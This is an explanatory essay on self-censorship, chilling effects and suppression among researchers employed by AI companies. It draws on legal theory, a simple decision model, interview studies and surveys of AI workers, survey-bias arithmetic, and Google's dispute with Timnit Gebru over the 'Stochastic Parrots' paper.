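# Self-censorship and chilling effects among researchers employed by AI companies

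## What counts as self-censorship by a company researcher

Researchers self-censor when, without being ordered to, they withhold, soften or redirect a statement or piece of research they believe is worthwhile because of the consequences they expect. At AI companies, this mainly affects critical research, whose findings could embarrass the researcher's employer or its industry, cost them money or restrict what they can do. For example, a study might show that a company's safety tests miss a dangerous behaviour.

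The companies in question are mainly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ scientists and engineers who train models, test them for failures and study their effects on users and society, and who publish some of the results as academic papers. Many of these researchers came from universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced careers through the affiliations on published papers and found a growing net flow from universities into companies. Deep-learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to move. At NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference, Google had the most accepted papers in 2019, with 167, followed by Stanford with 82. Companies have the data and computing power that such work needs. They also benefit from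 letting staff publish, because the chance to do open research and earn academic standing helps them recruit.

Company researchers work under conditions that are mostly absent from university jobs. They usually receive part of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares), and if they leave, they lose the unvested part, which they have not yet earned. A confidentiality agreement forbids them from disclosing the employer's non-public information. Company reviewers usually have to approve papers before submission. Reviewers have ordinary reasons to check a paper, such as catching trade secrets, customer data and mistakes, so an approval rule does not prove that anyone intends to silence the staff.

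In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, lost her job after a dispute with senior management over a conference paper on the risks of large language models, the systems that now underlie chatbots. Jurowetzki and colleagues describe this as a dismissal, but Google maintained that she had resigned. The dispute became public because there was a paper and Gebru spoke out. If a colleague had then decided not to start a similar paper, there would have been no record of that decision.

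Outsiders depend on company researchers to an unusual degree. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that often only the people who helped build a model know enough to identify its risks, and that the United States at the time required few outside checks, such as audits or tests before release. Both advocate a law to protect staff who report dangers, but an opponent of that law could accept these points.

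### Self-censorship, chilling and suppression

Suppression occurs when an employer blocks, delays or alters a piece of work, for example when a manager tells a researcher to delete a section. A researcher who deletes the section before being told to, because she expects that instruction, has censored herself. A chilling effect occurs when a rule, threat or example whose reach is uncertain or feared deters legitimate speech or research. All three can occur in one episode. If a company blocks a paper, and two colleagues hear about it and shelve related projects that no reviewer has seen, the company has suppressed the paper, its example has had a chilling effect on the topic, and the two colleagues have censored themselves.

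The idea of chilling comes from American constitutional law. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the account that legal scholars still treat as the leading one. He argued that because courts make mistakes, a speaker who knows her words are lawful may still fear that a judge will decide otherwise, or that she will have to pay for a defence even if she wins. Fear of punishment and uncertainty about the law together keep her quiet. Schauer distinguished this from the ordinary and welcome deterrence of unlawful acts, and called the subject a "branch of decision theory" (quoted in Penney, 2022, *Understanding Chilling Effects*). The US Supreme Court had already described the result in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), writing that critics who must be able to prove every fact in court "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

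Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect in constitutional doctrine as arising when governmental action indirectly deters a speaker from exercising her First Amendment rights. That definition needs some adjustment for an AI company, because the company is not a government and its rules can chill research in the everyday sense without infringing anybody's constitutional rights. Penney objects that fear of legal harm explains too little. He argues that people also conform to what they take to be the norm around them, so chilling affects what they say as well as whether they speak. On his account, a scientist may write a milder abstract because she has picked up which phrasing her colleagues consider responsible. That is self-censorship only if she thinks the stronger wording was right and gave it up to avoid their disapproval.

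Management scholars have studied a similar subject within firms. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) uses the term for situations in which employees widely withhold information about potential problems, and treats this as a condition of the whole organisation rather than a matter of individual timidity. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version for general readers, traces the condition to managers who fear negative feedback, think employees are self-interested and see agreement as a sign of health. Such managers seldom ask for criticism and react badly to it. Employees talk to each other about this and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both.

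Morrison and Milliken found that 85 per cent of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. Their 2003 study covered 40 full-time employees in a range of industries, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. It predates frontier AI developers and supports only the claim that the experience is common in offices generally. Their work also concerns what employees say to their bosses, but a company researcher may argue freely in internal meetings and publish none of those arguments, so silence towards the public needs separate evidence.

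Researchers may hold back by avoiding a topic altogether, so that no study exists and the public never learns what it would have found. They may do the study but soften the conclusion, for example by changing "the safeguard fails" to "the safeguard could be strengthened" or by moving the most damaging result to an appendix, which plays down the finding. They may also move the work elsewhere, by passing the idea to a university colleague or waiting until they have left the company. If that succeeds, the work may only be delayed, though it will lack any internal data the outside author cannot use. In anticipated review, a researcher does any of these before any review takes place because she expects company reviewers to object.

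### Hard cases

Philosophers disagree about where self-censorship begins. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, reserves the term for voluntary restraint. He argues that someone who reasonably believes a remark would destroy her career does not censor herself by staying silent, because she has no reasonable alternative. This definition is too narrow for studying what company researchers leave unsaid. Threats to a career vary in severity, and outsiders can rarely tell a ruinous one from a serious one. The paper goes unpublished in either case. Cook and Heilmann (2010), in *Censorship and two types of self-censorship*, distinguish restraint in response to an outside censor from restraint without one, but they have public censors in mind, and a company's reviewers are private.

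Festenstein's definition in *Self-Censorship for Democrats* (2018) suits company researchers better. He holds that withholding is self-censorship when a relationship of power explains it, which distinguishes it from tact and from a negotiator's reticence. An employer that pays researchers, reviews their papers and can dismiss them has this kind of power. His view suggests a practical test of whether a researcher would still withhold the work if every penalty and obstacle were removed. If she would, the restraint is her own judgement rather than self-censorship.

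Elford discusses the philosopher J. P. Messina's distinction between self-restraint, which rests on a sincere judgement that the words are out of place, and self-censorship, which rests on fear of personal consequences. Both can occur in the same paper. A researcher might discover a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon and leave the method out of her paper because criminals could use it. This is self-restraint, because she does not believe the method is worth publishing and would omit it even if she had no employer. If she also leaves out the fact that the weakness exists, believing that users ought to know of it but expecting anger from the product team, the second omission is self-censorship.

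Elford imagines a teacher who doesn't believe the syllabus but teaches it because she accepts the school's authority to set it, and he doesn't find her silence troubling. A researcher who keeps a trade secret because she thinks the company is entitled to it is in the same position. But if a researcher, to be safe, treats her confidentiality agreement as covering far more than it does, she has experienced a chilling effect.

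A researcher self-censors when she demands stronger evidence for a finding because she expects trouble over publishing it. For example, she might publish a favourable finding on the evidence she has, but require three more experiments before publishing an unfavourable one with the same support. This is self-censorship even though each extra experiment may be good science. Dropping a paper because it is weak is not self-censorship, for instance when the effect vanished in a larger sample. Nor is it self-censorship when a junior researcher drops a paper because a senior scientist finds the argument unsound and she trusts his judgement over her own.

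Changing a title after legal advice may or may not be self-censorship. Suppose a researcher titles a draft "Our model deceives users" and the company's lawyer proposes "Measuring inaccurate statements in a language model". If approval depends on the change, the company has altered the work, which is a minor form of suppression. If the lawyer only advises the change and convinces the researcher that the old title claimed more than the experiments showed, she has corrected an error. But if she still thinks the old title is accurate and gives way to avoid a quarrel, she has softened her conclusion and censored herself. If she had chosen the milder title to avoid a quarrel before any lawyer saw the draft, it would be a case of anticipated review.

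Finally, a researcher who never thinks of a question because nobody around her asks it is not self-censoring. She withholds nothing, and removing every penalty would not change her behaviour. Festenstein might count her, because his idea of power covers people whose surroundings have shaped their preferences. Elford argues that in such cases a person whose outlook has changed no longer feels any conflict between what she would say and what she lets herself say. Elford seems right that this is not self-censorship, but that does not settle how much such cases matter. A question can go unstudied for years because the people who joined a company already shared its outlook (self-selection) or because they sincerely changed their minds once there (persuasion).

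### A decision model

Schauer's remark about decision theory suggests a way of setting these considerations side by side. A researcher speaks when

*V* > *pL* + *e*

Here *V* is the value she places on speaking, *p* is her perceived chance of a penalty, *L* is what she would lose if penalized, and *e* is the certain burden of approval and delay. *V* includes the good she expects the publication to do, her sense of duty and any credit she would earn. It is lower if she thinks nobody will act on what she writes, which accounts for the futility that Morrison and Milliken describe. *L* may be a promotion, a job or her team's goodwill.

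If *V* is 10 on an arbitrary scale, *L* is 80 and *e* is 2, she speaks as long as 80*p* is less than 8, which means she puts the risk below 10 per cent. In general, she speaks if *p* is below (*V* − *e*)/*L*, so doubling the possible loss halves the risk she will accept. A slow approval process can silence her without any threat if it raises *e* above *V*. But if every paper waits three months, the delay discourages research of all kinds. It discourages critical work in particular only if critical papers wait longer.

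The same arithmetic explains why a researcher might soften a statement. Suppose she puts the risk at 15 per cent. The full statement is then worth 10 − 12 − 2, or −4, so silence, worth 0, is the better choice. A milder version might be worth only 6 to her but carry a risk of 2 per cent, which gives 6 − 1.6 − 2, or 2.4, so she chooses that version. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship (2025)* offers a fuller model, in which individuals facing a single authority choose how much dissent to express based on their desire to dissent, their boldness and the risk they perceive. The simpler inequality leaves out boldness. In it, a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1, although a cautious person would fear the unlikely but larger loss more.

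Because *p* is a perception, a rule can raise it without being enforceable. A non-disparagement clause, for example, forbids criticism of the employer whether or not the criticism reveals a secret. If no court would uphold the clause, many researchers would not know that. A researcher who did know could still expect a letter from the company's lawyers, months of worry and a bill for her defence, so the chance of some penalty rises even if the chance of losing in court does not. With the first set of numbers, and *L* unchanged, a clause that raises *p* from 5 to 12 per cent is enough to silence her. Bullock and Arnold make this point about the broad agreements that OpenAI pressed on departing staff before apologising in 2024 and promising not to enforce them. They write that any frontier developer could propose similar terms, and that the threat of a lawsuit could discourage people even if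 the lawsuit would fail.

Hearsay can also raise *p*. Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues infer that the dissent was the reason, the story spreads, and before long people widely believe that the company punishes critics, though the employee may have been passed over for a different reason.

Such a belief is hard to correct, because researchers who overestimate the risk stay silent and never test it. If *p* is high enough to keep everyone quiet, managers can truthfully report that the company has penalised no one for criticising it. They also have no record of the withheld criticism and, as Morrison and Milliken note, may take the silence for consensus.

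American courts have struggled with the same gap in the evidence. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how inconsistently the Supreme Court has treated it. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the Court ruled against people who said that army surveillance had chilled their speech, because a "subjective" chill was not a substitute for a specific objective harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, it ruled against lawyers and journalists who could not show that the government had intercepted their calls, which the government does not disclose. A researcher who says she was too afraid to write a paper faces a similar difficulty, because she can describe her fear but has no paper to offer as evidence.

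Outsiders hear disproportionately from people with a large *V* or a small *L*, such as researchers with strong convictions, savings, or a new job already lined up. These researchers can describe the pressures they faced, but they are less able to say how many of their colleagues faced the same pressures and kept quiet.

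## What interviews and surveys report

Several groups have offered anonymity to try to reach quieter employees at AI companies. Interviews can show in detail why someone holds back, but not how common this is. Surveys could measure that if respondents resembled the people who didn't answer. Academics conducted the most careful interviews, usually with staff whose job was to raise ethical problems. The other evidence comes mainly from a consultancy that urged the US government to intervene in AI development, a nonprofit that campaigns for whistleblowers, and a marketing agency.

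### The risks ethics staff describe

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of "responsible AI" teams, which check a technology company's products for unfairness and other harms. To find them, the researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and listed 85 professionals with varied jobs, backgrounds and employers. They then asked participants for more names and followed LinkedIn's suggestions. One of the four authors worked at Google Research, which gave the team inside knowledge but also a tie to the industry it studied.

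The team contacted more than 150 people, and fewer than one in six took part. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries about privacy, and others gave no reason. Four participants refused to be recorded because they thought it could endanger their position. Others hesitated to be quoted directly, especially if they still worked in the industry. These people were nervous about a confidential conversation with an academic, which suggests that they expected consequences from speaking. But the study does not report how many people gave each reason, and some may have cited an agreement as a polite way to say no.

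The lead author, Sanna Ali, conducted all the interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes. She told participants that she wanted to learn about organisational barriers to AI ethics work, an introduction that invites accounts of obstacles. She did not set out to measure how often people stayed silent.

Most interviewees said the engineers and managers they dealt with were friendly. One interviewee, whom the study calls Kate, said everyone told her they were happy to help. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Companies judged product teams by release speed and by targets such as revenue or monthly users, but seldom had a comparable target for fairness. Ethics staff usually had no authority to stop a launch, so they had to persuade people who would lose something by agreeing. A former ethics worker called Morgan said sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics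 team if it got in the way of a product.

When a company publishes ethical principles but has no fixed procedure for applying them, anyone who raises an objection does so in their own name and bears the consequences alone. Ali and colleagues call this the "individualization of risk". Sam, who had moved from a large technology company to a nonprofit, said that being "very loud" about slowing a product down was risky. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company and later left. He expected that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower, and he realised he had no protection.

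A few interviewees worked at companies that did have a procedure. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee reviewed any use that the assessment classed as sensitive. The interviewees usually liked this. In the decision model above, it would plausibly lower *p*, the researcher's perceived chance of a penalty, because every project gets the same questions and nobody has to volunteer to raise them. It might also raise *e*, the burden of approval. The study does not show whether people spoke more freely at these companies.

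Participants also thought the risk was uneven. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people most committed to the work tended to come from marginalised groups. She felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening, and had to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of what could happen to somebody in their position. Such an example might chill people who had no part in the original dispute, but Ali and colleagues document only that participants cited it as a warning, not that anyone abandoned a project because of it.

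Ayesha and several others raised their concerns, so the interviews are better evidence of the penalties people expected than of silence. Ali also spoke to Siva, a director outside the ethics teams, who said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may have been guarded with an outsider, or staff may not have told him about problems, leaving him to think there were few. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

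Some interviewees changed their language. Kate said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, because people found them loaded, and instead offered to help make a better product. Whether this is self-censorship depends on what she leaves out. If she reports that a face-recognition feature fails more often for dark-skinned users and calls it a quality problem, the team still learns about the failure. But if she thinks the company should not build the feature at all, she cannot say so by talking only about quality. Several interviewees had encountered cases where they thought a feature should not use AI.

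For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 engineers, managers and researchers in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. Participants got changes made by presenting them as quality control or preparation for regulation. They had more difficulty with speculative harms and with concerns that fitted neither description. *Minimum Viable Ethics* concludes that ethics work in industry is narrow because practitioners choose to pursue the issues that suit the business. Some of that choice may be self-censorship, but it may equally be sensible negotiation by people with little power. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to ask what each person would have proposed if there had been no penalty or obstacle.

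Both studies are now dated because the industry changes quickly. The companies in Ali and colleagues' sample had from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2022. The interviewees mostly discussed internal arguments over products rather than papers they had decided not to write. Safety researchers at frontier developers, which may describe safety as their purpose, could face different pressures.

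The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) announces a more recent study with a wider scope, based on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but could not put in place. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said the engineers worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". This is her summary of the interviews, and the announcement does not quote the engineers or give the number interviewed.

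Vlasceanu's main finding is about powerlessness, which is different from silence. An engineer who asks for a safeguard and is refused has not censored himself, but if he stops asking because he expects another refusal, he resembles the employees in Morrison and Milliken's work who thought speaking up was futile. The Manchester team plans a larger survey of engineers, which could show how many have stopped asking.

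### Concerns that insiders share in confidence

None of these academic studies focuses on researchers at frontier developers, who have been more willing to talk to people outside universities. In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person firm according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, to study AI risks. The resulting work includes the most direct claim that company lawyers have influenced what safety researchers publish.

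*Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a report submitted in November 2023, is an overview of the technology and did not involve a questionnaire. Harris, Harris and Beall write that researchers at large US technology companies told them that worries about public opinion and regulation heavily influenced decisions about releasing models and investing in safety. These worries reportedly also shaped the companies' published research, particularly on safety. The report also relays a concern that companies' legal teams were preventing researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks from advanced AI in papers and other public communications.

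If that is accurate, it describes suppression, because the lawyers were stopping the researchers. It could lead to self-censorship later, since a researcher who had lost a paragraph about catastrophic risk from one paper might leave it out of the next draft without being asked. But Harris and colleagues do not say how many people raised the concern, which companies they worked for or what the lawyers actually did. The account could come from one angry researcher or from twenty who described the same rule. An unhappy author talking to an outsider may also not distinguish between a lawyer who forbade a sentence and one who advised against it.

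In the same report, Harris and colleagues write that Anthropic openly discussed AI as a source of catastrophic risk, as did many researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So lawyers cannot have kept the subject out of all public statements at every company. They may have objected only at some companies, or only to certain claims, such as a statement that the company's own next model could be dangerous. Drafts with the lawyers' comments would show what they objected to, but only the companies and their staff have those.

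Gladstone's *AI Action Plan* (2024), which drew on thirteen months of work, refers to conversations with more than two hundred people, only some of whom were "formal and informal contacts" at frontier developers. The others included officials from three governments, cloud providers, safety organisations and security experts. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, the contacts at developers included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The companies did not immediately respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

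Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that the firm had become a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. Gladstone's sources can help show what worried researchers think, but researchers content with their employer had less reason to contact the firm. Harris also said that many of his sources expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they blew the whistle in public. Their reason for not doing so was partly to protect the public. A researcher who believes she can make the next model safer by staying may censor herself because she decides that one public criticism isn't worth losing that chance.

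The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, mostly agreed with the firm's account of the companies, though he already held similar views. He thought its presentation of the findings would not persuade an informed sceptic. His criticism seems right about the passage on lawyers and papers, which is a good reason to investigate legal review but can't establish how often lawyers removed references to catastrophic risk.

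The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that seeks better protection for AI company staff who report dangers, has also spoken to employees in confidence. In *Call on AI companies*, a post based partly on these conversations, AIWI asks the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

AIWI is campaigning for the policies to be published, which affects how much weight these conversations should be given. It says that every insider it has spoken to supports publication, but employees who choose to talk to a group campaigning for it are likely to favour it. In its post, AIWI invites insiders who disagree to get in touch and concedes that some companies' reporting systems may work well. It had formed an "okay" impression of one company from its conversations. It objects that neither staff nor outsiders can check whether the systems work, because five of the six companies it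 was following had not published their policies at the time of the post.

Staff who distrust company lawyers may have a particular reason to avoid official channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A researcher who believed that a lawyer had wrongly removed a warning from her paper would be complaining to that lawyer's department. She could reasonably expect little from this, even if the department handled every complaint fairly.

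### Attempts to count the silent

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82 per cent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent a fear of losing equity or vesting. If these are shares of the people who had stayed silent, about a third of all respondents named each fear.

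The headline figure is broad because Movchan counted anyone who had kept quiet, even once, about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy. An engineer who thought a chatbot could help someone make a weapon and said nothing would count, and so would one who said nothing about an exaggerated speed claim on a slide. The figure covers only internal meetings, so it doesn't show how many people dropped a study or softened a paper.

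The 82 per cent can't be applied to researchers at frontier developers without knowing how many people answered, how Movchan found them and whom it classed as an AI worker. The figure would be important if it came from five hundred researchers drawn at random from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but we would learn little about those companies from five hundred people who build customer-service software and responded to an advertisement about suppressed safety concerns. It would also help to know whether Movchan checked that respondents held the jobs they claimed. Mousicos reports that 72 per cent of respondents would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities, but this doesn't show who was surveyed, because worried people may have been more likely to respond or worry may be widespread in the industry.

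Even if accurate, the 82 per cent figure would not show that staff at AI companies are more likely to keep quiet than other workers. The closest figure from Morrison and Milliken's interviews, which were not about AI, was 85 per cent. Their question and sample were different, so the three-point gap is not meaningful. If asked whether they had ever kept quiet at work, a high share of workers almost anywhere would probably say yes. A better survey would ask about a particular type of concern over the past year, and would put the same question to staff at other technology companies.

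Survey results can vary greatly with the wording of the questions and the population surveyed. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at businesses in general. Three in ten employees said fear of retaliation made them feel unsafe telling their company about harmful or unethical behaviour by an AI system, but 90 per cent of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The respondents were not mainly people who build AI models, and employees who felt unsafe may still have spoken up. Still, the gap between executives' and employees' answers fits Morrison and Milliken's point that managers can take silence for agreement.

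### How response bias changes the answer

A survey can mislead even when everyone who answers is honest. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them, or 40 per cent, have censored themselves in the past year. If 20 per cent of those 400 answer a survey because they are glad of a chance to say so anonymously, but only 5 per cent of the other 600 answer, the survey will get 80 answers from researchers who had censored themselves and 30 from the rest. The reported rate of self-censorship would then be 80 out of 110, or 73 per cent.

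The response rates could also be reversed. If silent researchers fear that the company will trace their answers, perhaps only 5 per cent of them reply, against 20 per cent of their colleagues. The survey then receives 20 answers from silent researchers and 120 from the rest, and reports that 14 per cent of researchers are silent. The true share is the same in both cases. The overall response rates, 11 and 14 per cent, are too similar for the pollster to tell which kind of error she has made.

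In general, if *s* is the true share of silent researchers, *a* is the rate at which they answer and *b* is the rate at which the others answer, the survey will report

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. If the true rate were 40 per cent, silent people would have to answer about seven times as often as the others to produce a result of 82 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, they would have to answer about three times as often. If Movchan's respondents answered honestly and came from the right population, response bias alone could produce this result from a low true rate, but only if the bias were severe.

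In the first example, the pollster knows that 80 of the 1,000 researchers have censored themselves, that 30 have not, and that 890 did not reply. Without any assumption about those 890, the true rate could be anywhere between 8 and 97 per cent. A larger sample obtained in the same way would not solve this problem. She would need to persuade more of the 890 to answer, or find out how they differed from those who did.

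A survey invitation can itself create this bias. *Research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence* asks junior and mid-level staff at AI safety and evaluation organisations, such as METR and Apollo, to complete a survey about holding back their views. It first argues that declaring an open-door policy does little to overcome the effects of prestige. Readers who agree have a reason to take part, while those who think their teams argue freely may lose interest. A neutral invitation to a survey about working conditions would be less likely to select people by how they would answer.

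AIWI's latest survey, developed with Coventry University, tries to address some of these difficulties. AIWI opened it to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. A five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extension cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people can use. AIWI tells participants that it will not rank the companies, so exaggerating would neither help nor harm their employer.

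Protecting respondents' identities makes it harder to verify who they are. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so AIWI may be unable to calculate a rate for each company or correct for overrepresentation of one. To exclude impostors, it uses controlled entry points, questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and a search for inconsistent responses. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises full anonymity and says it collects no metadata. AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but the respondents who most need reassurance are the most likely to notice the discrepancy.

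Coventry's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions, which gives participants some protection but does not guarantee a representative sample. The partnership also has a link to AIWI's campaign for published policies. *AI Companies*, a version of AIWI's appeal, lists the Coventry academic Dimitrios Kafteranis among the supporters. AIWI had surveyed frontier-company staff before, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. AIWI was still inviting responses to the Coventry survey in June 2026 and promised a report, but does not appear to have published results by October.

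### Hiding individual answers

Researchers who take part in a survey may still lie if they doubt its anonymity. Social scientists sometimes use a list experiment to reduce this fear. They randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group receives a list of harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", "I reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I travel to work by train". The second group receives the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "In the past year I left a finding out of a paper because I feared my employer's reaction". Respondents in both groups report how many of the statements are true of them, without saying which.

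Because people are assigned to the two groups at random, the harmless statements should be equally common in both. If the first group reports an average of 1.5 true statements and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.4 implies that the sensitive statement is true of about 40 per cent of the second group. Nobody can tell from an answer of "two" whether a particular person left out a finding. An answer of "four" would reveal that they did, so survey designers choose harmless statements that are unlikely all to apply to the same person.

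This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose that each harmless statement is true of half the respondents, independently of the others, and that 200 researchers take part, 100 in each group. An estimate of 40 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 66 per cent. A direct question would have a margin of about 7 points if all 200 answered truthfully. A list experiment would need about 2,900 respondents to match that, which would be difficult to achieve among the research staff of a few companies.

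A list experiment also does not account for people who refuse to take part. Most of the 150 people whom Ali and colleagues contacted never reached a first question, and a promise to hide their answers would have helped only if they had believed it before they began. A survey that combined a list experiment with a direct question could at least show whether respondents were hiding something. If 20 per cent admitted leaving out a finding when asked directly and the list implied 40 per cent, that would suggest the direct question missed about half of the cases, subject to the wide margin of error.

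University researchers are easier to survey than researchers at AI companies. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics that monitors American democracy, was able to survey 760 political scientists. Universities usually publish the names of their academic staff, so a pollster can write to a whole discipline, send reminders and check whether professors at certain kinds of university failed to reply. AI companies do not publish such lists. A pollster could compile one from the names on company papers, but it would omit researchers who had never published, including any who had stopped trying to publish.

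University researchers would also make a useful comparison group. Professors may hold back for fear of students, colleagues, funders or politicians, so some company researchers would probably censor themselves whoever employed them. A survey could ask both groups whether they had left out a finding in the past year for fear of their employer's reaction. If company researchers said yes much more often, that would be better evidence that working for a company increases self-censorship than any figure for company researchers alone. The two groups would still need to have similar response rates and work on similar questions.

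## Changing research in anticipation of company review

Company review can change a study before any reviewer sees it. Suppose a researcher works for a company that runs a video service, and a colleague submits a paper for company review showing that the service recommends false health claims. Four months later the paper comes out without the service's name and with a more cheerful abstract. Nobody explains the changes, so the researcher guesses what the reviewers disliked. When she plans her own study of recommendations, she uses a public dataset instead of the company's data, asks how to make recommendations more varied instead of how often they mislead people, and keeps the word "harm" out of the title. The reviewers approve her paper in a week and may not know that she had considered a different study.

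An episode at Google comes close to this pattern. The company deliberated for months over its first paper on fairness in machine learning. Margaret Mitchell, who joined in 2016 and later led the AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, chose smile detection for her own first paper there, partly because people associate smiles with something positive. She still had rounds of meetings with lawyers about how the paper discussed race and gender. She may have chosen smiles to get the paper past company reviewers, because she thought a pleasant example would win over readers, or both.

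### Why unexplained refusals spread

When reviewers give a reason for blocking a paper, other researchers can tell whether it applies to their own work. Suppose a blocked paper named a product, discussed a legal risk, reported racial bias and used unreleased data. If the reviewers say the data was the problem, researchers who use public data have little to fear. If they give no reason, any of the four features could have been the problem.

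In an example using the decision model above, a researcher values publishing her study at 10, and puts the burden of approval at 2 and the work wasted by a refusal at 20. Her draft names a product and reports racial bias, two of the four features that might explain the earlier refusal. If she thinks each of the four is equally likely to have been the sole reason, she puts her own risk at 50 per cent, and submitting is worth 10 − 10 − 2, or −2. Removing the product's name lowers the value of publishing to 8 but also lowers the risk to 25 per cent, so submitting is worth 8 − 5 − 2, or 1. She removes the name and submits. Had she known that the data was the problem, she would have put her risk near zero and submitted the full version, which would have been worth about 10 − 2, or 8.

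Clear rules can also do a lot of damage. If a company openly banned its researchers from naming any product, the ban would stop more studies of the company's products than a vague rule that reviewers seldom applied. But researchers would know which work was still allowed, and outsiders could criticise the ban.

Unexplained punishments can spread fear in the same way. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said they had followed the working norms of the time and worried that former colleagues were now "unclear on where they stand". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside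 safety group and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. If OpenAI is right, a fuller explanation would reassure staff who had done nothing similar. Without one, a researcher who regularly talks to outside groups has to guess whether she is at risk. The letter is evidence of what three people contesting their dismissal feared for their colleagues, but not that any colleague changed a study.

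### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Gebru wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft, which Bender supplied. "Stochastic Parrots" warned that large language models used a great deal of energy, learned from more text than anyone could check for racism and sexism, drew effort away from other kinds of research and could produce convincing misinformation. It built on other people's research, with 128 references. Large language models were commercially important to Google, whose search engine relied on one called BERT.

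Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October, and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's account. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. In November her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru asked who had objected and whether she could change the parts they disliked. She eventually learned that her manager could read her a "privileged and confidential" document, but she could not know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply and, by her account, received only another order to retract.

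Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers from several departments judged that it fell below Google's standard and ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean added that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors.

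Gebru's team disputed the importance of the deadline. An internal analysis seen by The Verge (2020) showed that 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, but argued that these efforts were not enough.

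Google often ignored its own deadline, as the 41 per cent figure shows, but it might still have rejected another paper with the same gaps. Still, missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper, and Bender said she was open to adding more, so it is hard to see why the gaps would require a retraction.

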